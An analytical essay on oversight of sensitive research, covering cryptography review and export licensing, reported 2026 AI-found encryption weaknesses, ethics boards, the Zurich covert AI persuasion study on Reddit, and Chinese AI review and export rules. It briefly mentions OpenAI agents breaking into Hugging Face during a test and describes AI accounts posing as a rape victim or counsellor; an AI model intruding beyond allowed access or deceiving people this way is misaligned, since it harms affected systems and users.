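Davida's fear that the review would become compulsory did not come true. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the voluntary system still in place. The NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, and the review showed no sign of having discouraged academic research in the long term. It put little burden on authors because they could publish without waiting for the agency's answer.

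Because of the same feature, the system probably gave little protection. Anyone determined to publish a dangerous result could do so, and researchers abroad had no reason to take part. Wallerstein also doubted that other sciences could copy it. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the reviewing agency used cryptography every day and could quickly tell which papers mattered. Few other fields had a government reviewer with that much expertise or so few papers to review.

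### Export licences in the 1990s

Export control was compulsory. The State Department, advised by the NSA, licensed exports of most encryption products under the US Munitions List, including most systems with keys longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and a longer key makes the message harder to read without permission. Companies could sell strong encryption inside the United States but often exported weaker versions.

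In written answers that the journalist Abernathy (1992) published in *The NSA Papers*, the NSA said that it reviewed exports case by case and approved more than 90 percent of the encryption products the State Department sent it. It denied that the rules had kept any American firm from using encryption at home or in its foreign branches. The approval rate doesn't show how many companies weakened a product before applying or never applied, so it is a poor measure of how restrictive the rules were.

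Academic researchers had a different problem because they wanted to publish, and publication reaches everyone. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method he called Snuffle as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), the appeal ruling in his case, describes three versions of it: a paper with the analysis and equations, source code in the programming language C, and English instructions that restated the code almost line by line. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, which a computer must translate into object code before it can run the program.

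Snuffle was partly a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the original. Bernstein believed this distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build encryption out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

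Bernstein submitted the work to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export any of the three versions. He wrote to them repeatedly without finding out exactly what the rules covered, and finally sued. In June 1995, after the suit had begun, the department said he could publish the paper without a licence, but it still restricted the code and the English instructions.

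### What the courts held

Bernstein's case produced three rulings in a federal trial court in California and one on appeal:

| Year | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | District court | The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects Bernstein's source code |
| 1996 | District court | The State Department's licensing rules for encryption are an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it is published |
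| 1997 | District court | The Commerce Department's new rules fail for the same reason, and the department may not enforce them |
| 1999 | Appeals court, three judges | The Commerce Department's rules are an unconstitutional prior restraint, by two votes to one |

In December 1996, President Clinton gave the Commerce Department responsibility for nonmilitary encryption, and the department wrote similar rules. The ban on enforcing them did not take effect while the government appealed.

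Under the new rules, putting encryption code on a website that foreigners could open counted as an export, unless the programmer took precautions to keep them out. Printing the same code in a book generally did not, although the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan. An official could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The department had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

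Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that this system gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court required of such licensing schemes, including a short fixed deadline and prompt review by a judge. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Some cryptographers had already begun to censor themselves for fear of hurting later licence applications.

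The government argued that source code was different from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that its practical use does not remove its protection as speech. She said that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power over what people say.

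Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software is speech, and she left open whether object code had any protection. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court might have survived. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in direct and immediate danger, the usual ground for a prior restraint in the name of national security.

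Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought encryption code was mainly a tool, and that although academics might use it to discuss ideas, most people who received it wanted to keep messages secret. He also thought Bernstein could still argue that the rules violated his own rights, but could not ask a court to strike them down for everyone. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but conceded that Nelson's view had some merit, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

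A published ruling by three appeals judges normally binds federal trial courts across the western United States, but the ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the case. Fletcher's reasoning in the withdrawn opinion may persuade another judge, but no court has to follow it, and the trial court's rulings do not bind other courts either.

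*Junger v. Daley* is a better authority than *Bernstein* for the claim that publishing source code is protected speech, though some writers on AI policy still treat *Bernstein* as having settled it. In *Junger*, another federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. How far the law on prior restraint would protect AI research is an open question.

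The licensing system burdened researchers more than the voluntary review did. An academic who sent a paper to the NSA could publish without waiting for a reply. Bernstein, by contrast, spent years trying to learn what he was allowed to put online, and Phil Zimmermann was criminally investigated after publishing his own encryption program on the internet. The licensing system was also easy to get around, since a foreign government could buy the same code in a book.

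### The discoveries of 2026

AI companies made the "blockbuster" discovery that the NSA had feared in 1982. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the affected methods.

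They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. These are newer encryption methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

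On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a weakness can be serious without being usable yet, but the agencies did not explain the difference.

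### The reported request to pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their work on cryptography (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. At that point, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the story.

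Axios published a second account on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration had asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them had. VandeHei did not name his sources either.

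In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a request or announce a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

On 8 December the NSA denied that it was holding AI back, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The denial may contradict the news reports less than it seems to, since an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow subject and still believe that it was not slowing AI. The companies have confirmed the discoveries, their reports to the government and the limits on access. Reports of a request for a pause rely on anonymous sources, and the agency disputes them.

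### Whether secrecy would help

The first argument for a pause is that nobody can steal results that have not been produced. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei also pointed out that the companies are responsible for their own security.

Supporters of secrecy can also point out that encryption takes a long time to replace. In 1982 some of the US government's coding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems meant to last until 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move to post-quantum encryption, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Most organisations have less money and expertise, so a secret would have to be kept for considerably longer to protect everyone.

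Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued in *Fortune* that week against slowing the research. She favoured careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume the discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion. They also gave a reason that cryptographers have long accepted, namely that people should trust an encryption system only after experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it.

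Two of the companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports Goldwasser's argument because it suggests that a third team with a comparable model could do so too. If so, a pause at American companies would mostly delay the people who intend to warn the public. But her argument is only about independent discovery. Theft remains a worry because a rival could steal a result years before it would have found one alone.

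Restricting access to the findings is a better response to theft than stopping the research, and the companies say they have already restricted access. The small team described in the news reports would serve the same purpose, but outside cryptographers could not check the results or look for related problems. That matters less for defenders who already know what to install, and the government has told everyone to move to the post-quantum standards.

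Any such arrangement would also be less voluntary than the review of the 1980s. Academics could ignore the NSA's comments on a manuscript without losing anything the agency controlled. Anthropic and OpenAI would have more reason to comply because, according to VandeHei, the NSA also examines their models before release and sometimes delays them.

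## Ethics review of AI experiments on people

An institutional review board (IRB) at an American university can refuse to let an experiment on people start, whereas the NSA could only suggest changes to cryptographers' papers in the 1980s. IRBs review many studies of how AI affects people but little of the work that builds AI, and they usually have no power over companies.

### Who has to ask a review board

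An IRB has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone who is not a scientist. They review a study's plan to check that the researchers have kept the risks to participants low, that the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, and that people will know what they are agreeing to. The board can approve the study, ask for changes or refuse. It can also suspend a study that turns out to cause serious harm. If the risk is minimal and getting consent would make the research impracticable, the board may waive consent, and the researchers may have to explain the study to participants afterwards.

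These duties come from a federal regulation called the Common Rule. As Health Information & the Law explains, institutions must send research on people to an IRB, obtain informed consent and assure the agency supporting the work that they will comply. The duties come with federal money; HHS, for example, describes its version as binding on those engaged in research that the department conducts or supports. Many universities choose to review all their research on people the same way, and the FDA requires review for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays. Maryland extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state. In most other places, a technology company can fund its own experiment on its users without a board's approval.

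Much university research on AI doesn't reach an IRB either. Boards generally treat a study of an algorithm as research about software, so it falls outside the rule even if the algorithm could later affect millions of people, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out. Researchers who analyse public posts often skip review too. In one 2021 survey of studies that used data from the discussion site Reddit, only 13.9 percent mentioned an IRB or something similar, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

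### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows posts by friends. It hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For comparison groups, Facebook hid posts at random. It then counted the positive and negative words in these people's own posts.

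Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook* reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and that the opposite happened when they saw fewer negative posts. The effect was tiny. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by about a tenth of a percentage point.

A Facebook employee and two researchers with ties to Cornell University published the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014. Facebook had not told the users about the experiment. Cornell's IRB had decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own internal purposes. Cornell added that its professor had seen only results, not data on identifiable people.

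PNAS responded in July with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The editors wrote that consent and a chance to opt out are normally best practice under the Common Rule, which the journal expects its authors to follow. But Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the rule, and the rule did not bar the university researchers from using Facebook's data. The editors were concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out, but they did not retract the paper.

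The authors had argued that users consented when they accepted Facebook's data policy. *Forbes* then found that the company had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. In October 2014 Facebook set up a panel of its own employees to review sensitive studies.

Cornell's decision was a reasonable reading of the rule. That is troubling because it means no independent board may ever review an experiment if a company handles everything involving participants and the academics only help with the design and the writing.

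### Zurich's experiment on persuasion

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has almost four million members. They post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to join these debates without telling the members, the forum's volunteer moderators or Reddit. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

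The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best one. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions:

| Version | What the model had to work with | Replies that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% |
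| Community style | The post, after training on comments that had won deltas in the past | 9% |

Human commenters won a delta about 3 percent of the time. The gap is large, but two exclusions weaken the comparison. The accounts avoided posts that required knowledge of recent events, and the researchers dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted. The difference between the generic and personalised replies was well within the margin of error, so profiling people without their knowledge, which was among the most intrusive parts of the study, had no measurable benefit.

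Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they read every comment to check for harm, so they either missed these false identities or thought them harmless. They also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

In April 2024, a researcher then employed at the University of Zurich submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, which called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding and that the researchers are responsible for their own work (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers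 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Swiss law requires binding approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for most social science.

The team went ahead without informing anyone, breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. It still wrote in its draft that the committee had approved the study. Swissinfo reported in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the university later denied any responsibility, arguing that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment.

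Binding advice would have helped, but it would not have caught everything, because a committee that approves a plan for a language model cannot know everything the model will write. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the answer was worth an exception to consent. She would also have required the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards. The study would probably not have counted as low-risk with a language model posing as a trauma therapist, but Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen this.

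### Punishment by reputation

The experiment became public on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had told the moderators about it. The response required no regulator and consisted mostly of reputational sanctions, in which people punish conduct by publicising it, condemning it and refusing to cooperate with those responsible.

The backlash began with the moderators, who told the forum what had happened, listed the accounts, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Academics also criticized the study, including Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

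The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised. The faculty's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her.

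Academic jobs and grants depend heavily on publications, so leaving a study unpublished is a serious loss for a researcher. The moderators wanted that loss to deter others. In a statement quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*, they called non-publication "a reasonable consequence" for researchers who violate a community. The university kept the researchers' names private, so the public directed much of its anger at the university instead.

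Universities are unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because they operate under one name for a very long time and need volunteers, journals, funders and companies to keep working with them. The legal scholar Bloomfield argues that funders such as NIH govern science through prestige and access to data as well as money. An anonymous group has no reputation to protect and can open new accounts. Companies do have reputations, but they don't need to publish and can keep embarrassing experiments secret. The public learned of Facebook's study only because it appeared in a journal, and Facebook kept gaining users afterwards.

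Reputational sanction also depends on someone finding out. According to the draft, no forum member had said they suspected that AI was writing the comments. The researchers faced criticism because they disclosed the experiment, as they had planned. Someone running the same accounts for a political campaign would have kept quiet and might well have faced none.

Research on AI persuasion continued after the scandal. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reported experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems beat championship debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. In November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reported results from 3,160 participants. Some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic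 policy whenever the policy came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Both projects used recruited participants, and Kalla's shows that researchers can study even hidden persuasion that way. This weakens the Zurich team's defence that secrecy was necessary, though neither project tested how strangers respond to disguised AI accounts in a public forum.

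### Stanford's review of harm to society

At Stanford University, a group of professors tried to cover the AI research that IRBs leave out. Their Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020, looks at harm to society instead of harm to participants. It has no legal power. It works because a Stanford institute that funds AI research agreed to hold back grants until the review is finished:

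1. Applicants add a short statement to their proposal about what could go wrong for society, for particular groups or for other countries, and what they will do about it.
2. The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal, comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
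4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16 of them, including all six of the large grants. It eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects and heard back from 23. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their research, rising to 67 percent among those the panel had asked for a response. Almost three-quarters thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, so fear of a scandal like Zurich's may be one reason researchers cooperate.

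These results are encouraging but limited. With so few answers, the true share of researchers who felt an influence could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers were also judging their own work, and some had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody measured whether any project became less harmful.

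Some of the panel's conditions were mild. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress in workers, which an employer could use for surveillance. The panel asked for design features that would reduce this risk, but settled for a promise to protect the data and to explain the importance of privacy in every paper.

The review has continued, however. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which funds them, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires the statement. A researcher funded elsewhere can avoid the review, just as a private laboratory could avoid P3CO.

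### Whether such boards can judge danger to everyone else

Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. This limit is deliberate and sensible. Almost any discovery could eventually hurt someone, and a board without the limit could block research because its members dislike where it might lead.

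Limiting review to research with human participants excludes most of what people fear about AI. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with no human participants. Even if a university had run that test with federal money, its IRB would have had nothing to review.

If the sentence were removed from the rule, boards would still need standards for judging the danger and members who understand it. Stanford's experience suggests that outsiders can notice problems researchers miss, since panellists raised new ones in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. But the most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80 percent) and deliberate misuse (61 percent), and professors from many fields are better prepared to advise on bias than on misuse.

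One Stanford team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the review panel wanted it to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel, which began to write its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine, but nobody could yet tell the team what would make the work safe enough.

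*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) makes a more forceful proposal. Universities and funders would create committees that can veto the transfer or use of AI research when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law. Representatives of the people most at risk would have as much power on these committees as technical experts. Researchers could appeal, and the rules would protect anyone who refused to take part in military work. The paper cites IRBs and nuclear inspections as evidence that binding refusals can work.

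Sahoo and colleagues also offer a simple model of why ethics statements fail. In it, six people share responsibility for a project, and each of the other five has a 95 percent chance of doing their part. They calculate the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce as 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 percent. With a veto, they set it at 100 percent, so the model assumes that a veto works perfectly, which is the point in dispute.

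The proposal deliberately does not restrict inquiry or publication, so it would not stop a dangerous training run or a reckless test. Less careful rivals could also take the military contracts that a university turned down. A funder could solve this problem among its own grant holders by imposing the same condition on all of them. But a company that pays for its own research would not be covered unless a government made review compulsory, as China has done for some AI work in companies and universities.

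## China: ethics review of AI research and licences for exporting it

Since December 2023, companies as well as universities in China have had to get an ethics committee's approval before starting many kinds of research. Companies must also usually file a generative AI service with the authorities before opening it to the public, and since October 2026 they have had to register certain AI technologies before exporting them.

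### Which institutions need a committee

Ten official bodies, including the science ministry and the military's science committee, issued the review rules as trial measures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as other work that could raise ethical problems for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

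Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies each manage their own reviews. An institution that works on AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The measures do not define "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that it doesn't need a committee. An institution without a competent committee must commission a review from a committee elsewhere. Researchers without an employer can also apply for a commissioned review, as Zhou Weijia and colleagues (2024) point out in a Chinese journal of medical ethics.

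Local governments can add their own rules. In December 2024 the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau published guidelines that list the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need review.

### How the review works

An ethics committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the field, experts in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution. The researcher submits a plan, a description of the ethical risks and an explanation of how to control them, including in an emergency. At least five members must meet, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it with reasons, generally within 30 days. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to the same committee. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end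 the work.

Every project must have scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable relative to its benefits. For AI, the committee also checks that algorithms, models and systems meet the principles of "fairness, justice, transparency, reliability, and controllability". The measures set no tests or thresholds for these principles, so one committee could approve a model that another would refuse. A company also sets up the committee that reviews its own models, although the measures require it to let the members work independently.

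### AI projects that need a second review

The science ministry keeps a list of seven kinds of research that outside experts must review again. Four are in biology and medicine, such as basic research that changes the genes of human embryos. The other three can involve AI:

- "Human-computer fusion systems" that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A device that reads brain signals and stimulates the brain in response would be an example.
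- Models, applications and systems with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness". This could describe the algorithm that chooses posts for a social network, and probably any popular chatbot.
- Automated decision-making systems with "a high degree of autonomy", for situations that involve risks to safety or health. Software that drives a car would probably count.

The institution's committee must first approve the project. The institution then applies to the provincial authority or to the ministry in charge of its industry. That authority appoints at least five experts who do not sit on the committee. Two-thirds of them must agree, and the authority should generally reply within 30 days. The committee bases its final decision on the experts' opinion and then checks the project at least every six months. The institution must also enter the project in a national register.

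A listed project may therefore wait two months or more. Anyone who starts listed work without passing both reviews breaks the rules, even if the authority has not replied, so a slow authority could delay a project indefinitely without refusing it. If officials keep to the time limits, though, the wait is far shorter than the 29 months American scientists spent on their Covid-19 proposal.

The list poorly matches the dangers people worry about in frontier models. It has no compute threshold, and it does not mention hacking, weapons or automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A chatbot would more easily need the second review for its influence on public opinion than for its ability to attack computers. A test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would need that review only if officials decided that attacking software was a situation with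 safety risks.

### Penalties and the evidence of enforcement

The first violation listed in the measures is forging an ethics approval, which a court found He Jiankui had done. Others include starting research without a review and going beyond the approved plan. The measures set no fines or prison terms and leave punishment to other laws. They give institutions the main responsibility for investigating violations by their own staff.

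Each institution must send a yearly report on its committee's work to a national platform, but the measures do not require anyone to publish how many projects the committees refused or whom the authorities punished. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, the committees stop AI projects.

In the 2025 article *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System*, Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argued that ethics review in China suffers from formalism and can exist mostly on paper. Zhao thought this was because nobody has settled what a review of AI is meant to achieve, so its scope, standards and procedure remain vague. Zhao wanted to require committees only in sensitive fields and to have officials consider their findings together with a separate assessment of safety risks.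 The criticism is plausible, given how loosely the measures describe the standards for AI, but it is a legal argument and doesn't include a rate of refusals.

### The AI measures of April 2026

In 2025 the industry ministry and other departments drafted separate ethics measures for AI. The draft would require technology companies, universities and other organisations that create AI algorithms, models or systems to set up an ethics committee or pay for an outside review, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

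The ministry and nine other departments issued the final version in April 2026, still on a trial basis. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* explains that it applies to both research and technology development that may put human rights, public safety, health or the environment at risk. The measures adapt the 2023 system to AI and come with a list of "high-risk" activities, according to Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026). Under the system behind them, institutions mainly review themselves and experts step in for high-risk cases, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

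More rules followed within months. In *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, describes regulatory developments in July 2026 on AI ethics, AI agents and AI that imitates people, and sees a shift from broad principles to more detailed rules. All these rules still rest on regulations issued by government departments. A new article in China's Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen the ethical governance of AI, but it creates no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The national legislature included an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft.

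### Filing a service before it opens to the public

Generative AI has a separate filing procedure, run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public in China a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator looks mainly at what the service might tell its users, but also at the training data. CoinGeek's *China proposes new regulations for generative AI focusing on data security evaluation* describes a proposed standard that would require developers to give the authorities a detailed security report before launch and bar them from training on data that was more than 5 percent illegal or harmful.

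The filing rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for years without filing anything. Only the ethics review could cover that work, and only if the laboratory recognised that the project needed review. Geopolitechs reports that regulators tie ethical compliance closely to filing and security assessments. A company therefore has more reason to take the earlier ethics review seriously if it plans to sell its model than if it plans to use it only internally.

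### The proposal to control exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final list by early December.

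The proposed export bans include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and powerful agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Companies could apply for a licence to export restricted technologies, such as models trained on "important data" (a less sensitive category) and AI that helps find weaknesses in software.

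Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reported that the draft would also require a licence for a model's core technology if the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. An agent system could also need a licence if it planned tasks of 20 or more steps, coordinated 60 or more agents at once, or used at least 200 outside tools, in each case with a stated level of accuracy.

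What a company would have to do with a restricted model depends on how the model leaves China. In answers published by Xinhua (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained the main cases:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | No export licence |
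| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Deploys the model locally abroad in other ways | Ordinary licence |

Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper, would fall outside the controls. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. The ministry said companies in these cases could export almost as soon as they filed.

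The exemption for published work means that a company would not need a licence for a model it had already released. A company about to release a restricted model as open source for the first time would apparently need one, though officials would grant it automatically. This would be much less of a burden than Daniel Bernstein faced in the 1990s, but the government would still learn of a release before it happened. The ministry did not explain in its answers whether a scientist would need permission to publish a restricted method in a paper for the first time.

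Rong compared four leading Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Only ERNIE 5.0 would face a real restriction, because its developer, Baidu, has kept it closed, while the other three are open source.

### Registration in the meantime

With immediate effect, and until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the commerce ministry's website. This applies when an exporter transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The exporter reports the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

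Registration informs officials but does not require their permission. The announcement requires only registration, even for technologies that the ministries want to ban. DeepSeek and the model developer MiniMax had registered within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported this as an approval, but the Chinese article describes two companies completing a formality and going ahead. Neither company had replied to requests for comment.

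The clearest refusal in Chinese AI policy came through the control of foreign investment. The developers of Manus, an AI agent, built it in China and moved their headquarters and key staff to Singapore in mid-2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's office for reviewing foreign investments prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. Rong sees the case as a major reason for the new export rules, which would directly cover a change to foreign control.

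### Safety, politics and industry

The ministry presents the export controls partly as a safety measure. It says that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that the controls should keep AI under human control. The proposed ban on exporting such code fits that explanation well.

Other parts of the draft fit a safety aim badly. A model's place in the world's top ten measures commercial strength more than danger, and the ministry promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API. Open release would get an automatic licence, although nobody can recall a model's weights after people download them. If preventing misuse were the main aim, open release would be the hardest route to approve. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI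 exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the draft in China's competition with Washington, which has its own export controls, and Rong describes a policy that puts "technological sovereignty" first. Competition and sovereignty explain most of the draft better than safety does.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials consulted leading companies before publishing the draft and adjusted the limits on some AI technologies as the field developed. Two lawyers who took part said the final text reflected many of the companies' suggestions.

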